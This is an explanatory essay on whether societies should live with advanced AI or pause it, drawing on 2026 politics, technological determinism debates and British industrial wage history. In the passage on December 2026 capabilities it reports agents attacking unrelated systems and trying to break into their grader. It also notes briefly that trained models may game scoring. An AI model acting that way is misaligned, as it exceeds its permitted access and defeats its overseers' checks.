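# Living with AI or halting it: what industrialisation, theory and evidence say

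## What the question asks and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required a human mind, such as writing, programming and mathematics. It has improved quickly since about 2022, and people disagree about what to do as it improves further. Some expect societies to adapt to it as they did to steam and electricity, painfully in places but with great benefit in the end. Others want governments to slow or stop its development, or even withdraw some of what companies have already released.

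Two American politicians argued the opposing cases in late 2026. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate in early December that AI is a "national emergency". His bill would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and pause work on other advanced systems until new safeguards exist, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Sanders granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

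President Donald Trump had taken the other side at the United Nations in September. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that he rejected any global scheme to control AI less than an hour after Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in favour of the "responsible pacing of AI". Trump argued that the people now warning about AI had raised false alarms before, over the climate. He also appealed to rivalry, saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). Trump wants "super intelligence" to be the official name for all AI, but Sanders uses the word for something much narrower. A week later Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The same day, six companies signed a White House accord to police themselves, with outside evaluators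 and independent board oversight (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). So even supporters of full-speed development accept some checks, provided that the companies run them.

### Three questions that come apart

Sanders and Trump disagree about whether anyone can change the course of AI, whether anyone should if they can, and whether humans can live well beside AI that matches or exceeds them. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, and people hold some surprising combinations of answers.

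In a June 2026 post, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued that the world would be better off if it were able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier AI, the most capable models that exist at a given time (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The company admitted in the same post that nobody has that option yet. Without a coordinated global slowdown, it wrote, "we are left with the current situation", in which many actors build powerful technology at great speed (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

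Matthew Barnett took nearly the opposite view in a 2023 debate that the blogger Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. He thought a pause might well take hold but would be harmful. He argued that supposedly temporary moratoria on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering had become permanent, and that an AI pause that dragged on in the same way would either end in a sudden burst of progress or need ever harsher international pressure to continue.

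Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes halting AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build it first, because its benefits are large, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He still wants development to slow down. His opposition to a pause is slightly at odds with his company's June post, though someone can want the ability to stop AI development without wanting to stop it.

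Amodei can be hopeful about living with AI without favouring full speed, and others can be pessimistic without favouring a halt. In 2023, Alexander guessed that AI had about a 20% chance of destroying the world. He also guessed that a world which never got AI had a better than even chance of ruin or steep decline within a century, so he favoured short, well-aimed pauses over a permanent stop. His reasoning matters more than his numbers. He compares AI with what would happen without it, which may not be safe.

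In practice, the answers do cluster. David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the same debate, concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who expected alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) to go well opposed pausing. He thought most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that particular systems are safe. If Manheim is right, evidence can change people's minds in this debate.

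The question also covers who decides how fast AI develops. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He thinks regulation can steer any technology by changing what earns money, but he objected to letting AI companies set the pace, especially the one winning the race. Someone can therefore agree with Amodei that AI should slow down but reject his plan because he proposed it.

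### What the words mean

In 2023, Manheim was most surprised by how misleading the terms were, with many opponents attacking something supporters had not proposed. The terms below are ordered from the fastest course to the most drastic.

| Course | What happens |
|---|---|
| Full speed | Companies develop AI as fast as they can. |
| Pacing | AI capabilities grow more slowly, but development goes on. |
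| Pause | Developers stop training or developing more capable AI until a stated date or condition. |
| Ban | Developers stop, with no date for resuming. |
| Reversal | Society withdraws a technology already in use, or gives up the ability to make it. |

Manheim found a sizeable group that, for safety reasons, wanted to reverse AI development to where it was before GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

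Coexistence means a lasting state in which humans share a society with AI systems at or above human ability and keep their safety, their livelihood and their say. It is not on the scale because it is an outcome, while the other positions concern how fast AI should be developed. Someone might favour a pause as the surest way to reach coexistence, or a ban because they think there is no way to reach it.

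Real proposals can fit more than one of these categories. Sanders would ban one thing and pause another. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. These conditions make it strictly a pause, but scientists might never reach that consensus, in which case it would in effect be a ban.

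Pacing is the loosest of the terms, since it covers any speed short of the maximum. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. At the end of November, Anthropic said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research on improving later ones. It also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei asked for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

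The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. He had already compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85, and his own advice is to stop the car.

Häggström's image assumes a precipice, and he says he did not choose it out of generosity. But it does identify the crux, which is that slowing down helps if the driver learns something useful in the extra time. Amodei thinks researchers now would, because current models are capable enough to go wrong in instructive ways. He compares studying the models of 2023 to doing human psychology on bacteria. He also thinks "even an extra year or two" would cut the risk greatly. Fourteen days is very little by comparison, and Anthropic itself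 calls it a first small step.

### How a frontier model is made

Every proposal to slow AI acts on some stage of making or using a model. There are four of them.

AI developers need many thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make the best chips. Developers also need enormous collections of text, computer code and images. Much of this data comes from the internet, and some is produced by other AI models.

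The next step is to train the model, which is a very long list of numbers that turns an input into an output. During pretraining, the longest phase, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, a program compares the prediction with the real text, and an algorithm adjusts all the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program can score, so that behaviour which scores well becomes more common. Because the model's abilities come from training and not from hand-written instructions, nobody can tell what it will do simply by reading its numbers, which is much of the reason safety testing is slow. Scoring also adds a risk that the model may learn to get high scores without doing the task properly.

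In the last stage, people use the model. A model that only answers questions is a chatbot. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The agent receives a goal, picks an action such as searching the web or running a program, gets the result and picks the next action. Many agents can work together, including on building the next model. When AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones, researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

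Most plans for a full pause target chips, which are bulky and traceable, whereas data and finished models are easy to copy. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that a working pause would require governments to ban models trained with more than a set amount of computing (the suggested limit was the amount used for GPT-4), monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join the pause. American voters have backed a cruder way of limiting computing. By Giella's count, they helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data centre development in the November 2026 midterm elections, although opposing a data centre nearby is not the same as wanting to slow AI. Copyright claims instead apply to data, while Anthropic's six-week delay applies to training and its 14-day wait applies to use.

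The effects of a pause depend on which stage it stops. If it stops training while chip makers carry on, computing power accumulates, and developers may make one very large advance when the pause ends. Critics call this the compute overhang. Limits on computing also become less effective over time. As Alexander pointed out, training methods grow more efficient and chips improve, so a run that needs a monitored data centre today may eventually need only a laptop. He estimates that even drastic limits would gain a few decades at most.

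### What AI can do in December 2026

Agents now do much of the work of building AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Four years earlier, models could barely write a coherent line, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which described similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Progress has sped up again since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next AI. Agents have also done things nobody asked them to do. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears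 that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over machines across the internet. But much of the economy still consists of physical jobs like cutting hair and soothing toddlers, as Kishtainy noted in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025).

### The comparison with industrialisation

In Britain in 1760, people made most goods by hand, at home or in small workshops, and drew their power from muscle, wind, water and wood. Over the next few decades, inventors mechanised cotton spinning and then weaving. Ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke, and coal-fired steam engines pumped out mines and later drove mills, trains and ships. Families moved from villages to factory towns. For a long time the effect on the whole economy was small. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whom Kishtainy cites, found that steam's gains came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were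 a small part of the economy. To keep its lead, Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824, but the knowledge spread anyway. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and helped to set up water-powered spinning in Rhode Island. Belgium, France, the German states and the United States industrialised during the nineteenth century, and Japan followed towards its end.

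Both camps appeal to this history because it began with decades in which output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and ended in a standard of living that hardly anyone would give up. Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because they came to be used across the whole economy, and Kishtainy thinks AI probably belongs with them. Those who call AI a "normal technology" go further and expect it to spread as gradually as those technologies did. The comparison is in doubt because AI has begun to help design better AI, which steam engines never did. A less discussed limit is that Britain never paused industrialisation, so its history shows what absorbing a technology is like but not what a pause would have done. Governments in 1800 also had few of the policy tools that governments have now.

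### What kind of evidence could settle it

Whether people can change the course of a technology is partly a philosophical question. Technological determinists hold that human choices barely alter that course. Past cases of restraint test this view, but people interpret them differently. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe took nuclear weapons as a sign that pauses are impossible, because many countries built the bomb. Manheim drew the opposite lesson, because some arms treaties succeeded and fewer countries built the bomb than would have without them. A precedent can show that restraint worked under certain conditions, but someone must then check whether AI meets them. Formal models of rival states and companies help clarify which assumptions a joint pause depends on, but they cannot show that those assumptions hold. The attempts to slow AI since 2023 are the most direct test, though they cover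 only a short period.

No experiment will show whether a society *should* slow AI. Economic history gives some idea of who is harmed when a society absorbs a new technology, and how badly. Decision theory helps us weigh irreversible harms and the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. Surveys record what the public and experts want, which should matter in a democracy even where their forecasts are wrong.

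The evidence on coexistence is the thinnest, because nobody has yet lived beside AI that exceeds humans at nearly everything. Experiments and employment data cover the AI that people use now. In June, the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group sceptical of pauses, cited such data as reassurance. It noted that three years after the first open letter calling for a pause, AI had spread widely, humans were still around and American unemployment stood at 4.3%. This is fair evidence against predictions of mass joblessness by 2026, but it has much less bearing on systems that did not exist in 2023, including agents that break into computers nobody told them to access.

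## Is the course of technology already set?

Mechanize is a startup that wants to automate every job in the economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue that somebody will do so whatever Mechanize decides. They write that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the future of civilisation "to a first approximation". They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The essay is useful for testing technological determinism because it applies the idea to AI unusually bluntly and drew several good replies.

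Barnett and colleagues argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, forming a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before learning to grind lenses. As evidence, they cite how often inventors independently come up with the same thing at about the same time. They also point to societies that developed separately but ended up alike. When Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

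The founders' next argument is about incentives. Governments have held back nuclear power, but the founders think that was easy because coal, oil and gas do much the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain's ban on exporting machinery also failed, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. The founders admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but they reply that it became feasible only about a generation ago and would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage. So their claim is narrower than the image of the stream suggests, since it covers only technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

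They then apply the rule to AI. They argue that since a machine could in principle do any task, a country that goes without AI will fall far behind, and that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that helps them. For example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues conclude that full automation is coming and, separately, think it would be good for people.

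### Four claims in one

Someone who calls AI inevitable may mean any of four things, and each of them is a problem for a different group.

| Claim about advanced AI | Who needs it to be false |
|---|---|
| Somebody will invent it eventually. | Supporters of a ban |
| Somebody will invent it soon, whatever anyone does. | Supporters of a pause or of pacing |
| It will take one form. | People who want to steer it, for example towards AI that assists workers |
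| Everyone will use it. | Supporters of reversal, and any country that wants to go without |

A pause only has to delay advanced AI, so it can work even if the technology is certain to arrive eventually. Barnett and colleagues write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and they accept that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible. If they are right, a permanent ban would fail, but a pause could still work. They object to a pause because they would rather have the benefits sooner.

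Matthew Barnett himself warned in 2023 that a pause on AI might become permanent, as some earlier moratoria had. That warning is hard to reconcile with the 2025 essay, which holds that giving up a transformative technology altogether "seems to be beyond our capabilities". He could reply that nothing those moratoria covered offered an overwhelming advantage.

A pause can give legislators, schools and employers time to prepare if the date of AI's arrival can still change, but it can lead to a safer design only if AI's form can change too. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, uses the end of the British Empire to argue that how a change happens matters even when the outcome is fixed. Britain was always going to lose India, Canada and Australia. But Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions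 of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The comparison shows that inevitability is a poor reason for not caring how something happens, though it doesn't show that slower is always safer, since a long retreat can also go badly.

### Inventions that arrived twice

The best evidence for the tech tree is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran the first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. *Progression of the Inevitable* also lists logarithms, photography, the typewriter and the prediction of the planet Neptune. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought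 that such "multiples" were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

Kelly (2010) concluded from this that if inventions converge as species do in evolution, rerunning history should produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

But Hall and Héroult worked from the same chemistry in the same period of history, and no government was trying to stop them. Their case shows that individual inventors are replaceable, but not that the same inventions would appear if history were rerun. If a single company stops work on AI to prevent its arrival, someone else will probably build it. The case has much less bearing on a pause that binds everyone. Another weakness of the lists of simultaneous inventions is that they include only things somebody invented. Nobody can compile an equally good list of things people could have invented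 but didn't, so nobody knows how often a feasible invention is never made.

Societies that developed separately come closer to a second run of history, and their record is mixed. Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago is unconvinced, because people can push a barrow and the Incas had llamas. He also mentions the ancient Greeks, who built a primitive mechanical computer in the second century BC. Nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These examples seriously weaken the claim that a useful invention soon follows once its ingredients exist, and they weaken the claim that everyone will use it even more. They do little to weaken the claim that somebody will eventually invent it.

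There is some direct evidence on timing for AI. Using the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA, Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the same pattern on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. In his account, the main ideas behind neural networks had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive. Once it is cheap enough, any doctoral student can experiment, and a breakthrough is unlikely to go undiscovered for long. The price of computing therefore largely determines when each advance happens, which is another reason for plans to pause AI to focus on chips.

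### Heilbroner, Ellul and Winner

The idea is much older than AI. Karl Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, Smith (1994) says that this remark started the modern debate and that the economist Robert Heilbroner renewed it among historians of technology.

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, split Marx's remark into two questions: whether technology develops in a fixed order, and whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society. He thought the order was roughly fixed. Besides simultaneous invention, he noted that technology makes few leaps (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500) and that scientists can often predict in general terms what will be possible decades ahead. He argued that this is because an age can build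 only what its knowledge and workshops allow. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but as a toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood far better what steam could do, but they still struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder, and a steam-based industry had to wait for metalworkers who could do it reliably.

Heilbroner was more careful than his successors at Mechanize. He knew of no empirical studies of the question, and he said that his evidence fell well short of proof. He also allowed that societies choose where to apply their inventiveness. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then in England, but did not last in either. It succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions. Heilbroner was more cautious still on the second question, whether technology determines the form of society. Marx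 had written that the steam-mill produces a society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner changed "capitalist" to "manager", because the Soviet Union had managers but no capitalists.

Heilbroner ends his article by explaining determinism itself historically. He wrote that it belongs to a period in which markets and science have set technical change loose while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". On this view, machines seem to make history because institutions are weak, and a society could make determinism less true by building stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, treat the same pattern as close to a law of nature. The AI companies' accord with the White House leaves them to police themselves, which suggests that the agencies Heilbroner described are still fairly rudimentary.

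Other writers of the period were gloomier. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, by which he meant roughly the takeover of life by whatever works best. In his account, people still choose, but under so much pressure that they choose the efficient option. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, described technology as having become autonomous. A technology that nobody controls need not be heading anywhere in particular, so this view does not make Winner a determinist. As Dafoe recounts, Winner worried about drifting on a "sea of unintended consequences", which is nearly the opposite of following a fixed course. Winner also thought that a technology's form mattered politically. He argued that nuclear power calls for central control and heavy security, whereas wind and solar power allow a more decentralised politics.

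Historians and sociologists then turned against determinism. They studied inventions in detail and found competing ideas, dead ends, and no evidence that the bicycle had to look the way it does. When Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for this work, colleagues told him that determinism was a straw man that no serious scholar believed.

### Dafoe's mechanism

Dafoe thought critics of technological determinism had dismissed a real pattern because their methods could not detect it. Scholars who study a few people over a few years tend to find choice, while those who study whole civilisations over centuries tend to find regularities, and both can be right. Determinism lacked an account of how millions of free decisions could add up to a predictable course, and Dafoe supplied one in a 2015 article that grew out of his thesis.

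Military and economic competition shapes the course of technology through selection. When a new technology appears, most groups can ignore it until one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. Sooner or later, its neighbours either adopt the technology too or lose resources to those who have. Over a long enough period, the societies that remain are the ones that adopted it, even if most people would have preferred to do without it. An older argument against determinism held that technology only opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Wars can be rare, because governments foresee defeat and adopt the technology beforehand.

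Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about two and a half centuries, brought gunmakers together and, by his account, paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within about 15 years Japan had overthrown its old order and was importing Western industry as fast as it could.

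The mechanism works only if the technology gives its users a material advantage, rivals can reach those who refuse it, and enough time passes for the advantage to have an effect. Japan held out as long as it did largely because it was an island. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined and that the world now shares much more of a common culture, and both changes could weaken the constraint. But he notes that appeals to national security still sway politicians almost everywhere.

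Drago's examples fit Dafoe's account better than Drago's own. Drago says many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state because they lacked the kind of competition that produces one, which is what Dafoe would predict.

Applied to AI, the mechanism is a serious objection to one country stopping alone. A country that gave up advanced AI while its rivals continued could not hold out for two centuries, because AI improves far faster than ships and guns did and oceans do not keep it out. But if all the leading developers stopped together, none of them would gain the advantage that drives the process, so a halt depends on whether rivals can make and keep such an agreement. Dafoe's thesis also describes a level of selection above economic and military competition, in which a society may beat its rivals and then ruin the environment it depends on. Selection removes such a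 society only after the damage is done, and if the technology endangers everyone at once, there may be no wiser society left to replace it.

### The replies to Mechanize

Drago's main positive example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels were cheaper for a long time, but governments and investors who worried about the climate paid for wind and solar power until they could compete. He wants the same for AI that keeps people in work. The example is good evidence that societies can change the form a technology takes, but weaker evidence for a pause, because people kept burning coal during the decades that wind and solar took to mature. Barnett and colleagues would also say that it proves their point, since wind and solar produce the same electricity as coal. Drago therefore has to show that AI which assists people can be about as productive as AI which replaces them. In 2025 he could point out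 that assistants were useful while autonomous agents were still unreliable. That part of his case is much weaker now that agents do much of the work of building AI.

Dafoe is sympathetic to steering technology but doubts that it is easy. It requires finding two workable paths and foreseeing where each leads, and anyone who can reliably spot even one workable next step could make a fortune from it. He still favours extra work on AI safety, which he likens to inventing the seat belt before the car. But he suspects that some of this work would have happened anyway, since unsafe assistants make poor products. The safety researchers who developed training from human feedback may have sped up its arrival by only a couple of years.

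Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people develop must have offered a decisive advantage and that any they abandon must not have. This is partly right. People can judge in advance whether a technology is likely to bring a "quick, overwhelming" advantage, so it would count against the theory if the world permanently gave up a technology that nearly everyone had expected to bring one. But Barnett and colleagues don't list such technologies before looking at the results, and because their prediction has no date, they can always say that an abandoned technology will be developed later.

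The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago thinks its talk of inevitability is mainly a way to recruit them, since people who really believed that automation was certain would have no need to work for it. That doesn't follow, because the founders can believe that automation is certain but its date is not. But then they have again conceded that the date is open. Their company exists to bring automation forward, which makes sense only if people can change when it arrives. However, one company can speed automation up by itself, while slowing it down takes nearly everyone.

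Jan Kulveit objects that the essay leaves out agency, in particular the chance that humanity will get better at acting together. A civilisation able to form intentions and carry them out could choose which technologies to develop. Kulveit sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that makes human labour worthless. The gap he identifies is real, because Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. But Kulveit grants that humanity is not yet well coordinated, and he offers little evidence that it is improving quickly enough to matter for AI. He also accuses the founders of rationalising what they had already staked their careers on, which may be true but would not make their argument wrong.

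The philosopher Nir Eisikovits wrote *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024) a year before the Mechanize essay, in response to general claims that AI is inevitable. He advises people to notice who makes these claims, because companies that sell AI gain when customers believe them. The advice applies to Drago too, who co-founded a company that builds AI to represent individual users. Eisikovits's best example is the smartphone. Americans treated it as a fact of life for about 15 years, until evidence of harm to teenagers accumulated and school districts began to ban it from classrooms. The bans show that people can restrict a technology in particular places after it has spread, but not that they could have prevented it, and nearly all of those teenagers still own a phone. His other evidence, that AI had had almost no economic effect by July 2024, is now out of date. He accepts that no great power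 can comfortably fall behind on weapons, but says that thinking only about the race makes people forget arms control.

### What senators thought possible

If inevitability is partly a matter of belief, legislators' beliefs about AI matter. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values. Leach identified them in 15 hours of testimony from 21 people by sorting the witnesses by the interest they represented, coding the testimony statement by statement in passages of one to six lines, and grouping the passages into themes.

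People often said outright that AI's advance was inevitable. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker said that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned the experts who wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and few law officers. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, testified at that hearing.

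Leach argues that senators adopted these beliefs from the industry and so came to see slowing AI as outside their power. The quotations show convincingly that both groups talked this way, but not who persuaded whom. Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony. Leach interprets the passages and does not count how often each belief appeared or compare what senators thought before and after hearing testimony. A legislator might also doubt that a pause will happen simply because he expects too few votes for it.

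Even so, Blumenthal's remark is strange. A shortage of rules and law officers is a fact about government, and he was chairing a Senate subcommittee on the subject. Leach also finds it odd that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable but warned that heavy regulation would stall it. Both could be true if they meant that American rules would send the work to China. But by saying that regulation can slow innovation, they admitted that its speed is open to choice.

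### Whether the belief makes itself true

The belief that AI can't be slowed could plausibly make itself true. Legislators who hold it will not spend effort on trying, and the lack of rules then looks like proof that they were right. Dotson (2015) treats determinism as an obstacle to democracy because citizens don't debate what they take to be unavoidable. Similarly, a developer that expects its rivals to go ahead regardless has a reason to go ahead too, and its rivals can then point to it as a reason to do the same. In its June 2026 post, Anthropic regrets that nobody can yet slow AI down, and it seems to be writing as a company in this situation.

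Winner's work suggests that the belief that technology's course is already set does most harm early. In a passage that Leach quotes, he wrote that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" a society introduces a technology, because money, equipment and habit soon make the early choices hard to change. If he is right, the belief could have been false of AI in 2023 and yet become truer each year as companies build data centres and customers come to depend on them.

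But belief can't be the whole explanation. Marx called the proletarian revolution a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to help bring it about, but, as Drago observes, the global revolution never came. The belief matters most where developers would rather slow down and continue only because they expect others to. If a rival wants to win, giving up one's own fatalism won't stop it. Dafoe had a similar worry about the constructivists, that people who think everything is open to choice may spend their effort on changes that the system will counteract just as strongly. Nobody has yet tested how much of the AI race is due to expectation and how much to real rivalry. Blumenthal's forecast has held up so far, although one of his Senate colleagues has now proposed a bill that includes a pause.

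## What industrialisation did, and how far AI resembles it

If rivalry does keep AI development going, the closest precedent for what follows is Britain, the first country to adopt powered machinery. Britain grew far richer from it, but most of its workers waited about two generations for their share. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (what a worker's pay would buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who published his account of the misery of English workers in 1845, just as that period was ending.

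The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions were spreading. Output per worker grew by 0.63% a year, but average real wages did not grow at all.

### Why wages lagged, and whether they did

Allen blames a shortage of capital, which here means machines, buildings, houses and roads. The new inventions let each worker produce more, but only with more equipment, and employers could not easily substitute workers for equipment or equipment for workers. In Allen's model, when labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms raise capital per worker by only about 2%. Capital was therefore in high demand, and the return to its owners rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers on average saved nothing, while landlords saved about 14% of their income and capitalists about 20%, so the growing profits paid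 for the mills and houses that the economy lacked. After the middle of the century, the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages rose with output.

On this account, the profits that made the period so unequal also ended it. Taxing them heavily to make the transition fairer might therefore have prolonged the period, unless the government had invested the money itself.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that there was much of a pause to explain. Allen had relied partly on Crafts's earlier estimates of British output, and Crafts revisited the question with newer ones. Much of the dispute is about prices. Labour's share of national income is the average wage divided by output per worker, so it must fall if output per worker grows faster than wages, provided both are adjusted for the same prices. In the British case they were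 adjusted for different prices. The choice matters because cotton cloth and other manufactures became cheap, but workers spent much of their money on food and rent. Crafts estimates that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9%, pay measured against the prices of what Britain produced by 39.8%, and pay measured against the cost of living by 27.1%.

On the dates that Allen used, the two accounts compare as follows.

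| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | up 46% | up 38% |
| What wages would buy | up 12% | up 21% |
| Labour's share of national income | from about 60% to about half | from 57% to 59% |

Crafts agrees that profits took a growing share of income, from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860. But he thinks this came at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%, and not of workers. Allen's model can't settle this, because its inputs include the fall in labour's share that Crafts disputes, from 68% in 1770 to 58% in 1860. The model does reproduce the date at which wages began to rise, which was not an input.

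Some historians are more optimistic than either. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages*, object that most estimates multiply a day's wage by a guess at the number of days worked. They used the pay of workers hired by the year instead. Crafts calculates that real earnings in their series rose by 35% between 1780 and 1840, but he sees no good reason to prefer it. Even in the optimists' figures, the average worker gained little before the 1810s.

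Slow growth may still have been an achievement. Britain's population grew three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as it had earlier in the eighteenth century, which in pre-industrial times would have made people poorer. Crafts estimates that real wages would have fallen by about a quarter under those conditions, but they rose by nearly 12%. So if Britain had halted its machines in 1770, living standards would probably have fallen.

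Crafts warns economists not to treat this history as a preview of AI. In Britain productivity rose slowly and labour's share of income held up, whereas people worry that AI will raise productivity quickly and take the gains away from workers. If he is right, the comparison is less alarming than Allen's figures suggest, but also less reassuring, because it gives no example of a society that absorbed rapid change.

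### The weavers

National averages don't show what happened to the people whom machines replaced. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) follows one such group, the weavers who made cotton cloth on handlooms at home. Machines helped them at first. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300. Yarn became cheap and plentiful and had to be woven, so many former spinners became weavers, and for about 20 years weavers lived well.

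Handloom weavers' pay then collapsed, from 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while pay in the cotton factories stayed at around 120. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. There were 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and, by Crafts's figures, 43,000 in 1850.

The weavers' distress may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics. In 1819 he assured Parliament that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. In 1821 he took this back in a new chapter of his main work, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, nobody would need to hire people. Acemoglu and Johnson admit that nobody has found when he changed his mind, but he joined Parliament's committee on poor relief between 1819 and 1821,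 and they think he learned from what he heard there.

Their explanation of his error is that a machine can raise average productivity (output per worker) while lowering marginal productivity (what one more worker would add), and employers pay for marginal productivity. A fully automatic mill with a single caretaker has enormous output per worker and no reason to hire another caretaker. Spinning machines had raised the value of an extra weaver, because somebody had to weave the yarn. When power looms arrived, spinning was already mechanised, and no other stage of the work needed hundreds of thousands of people.

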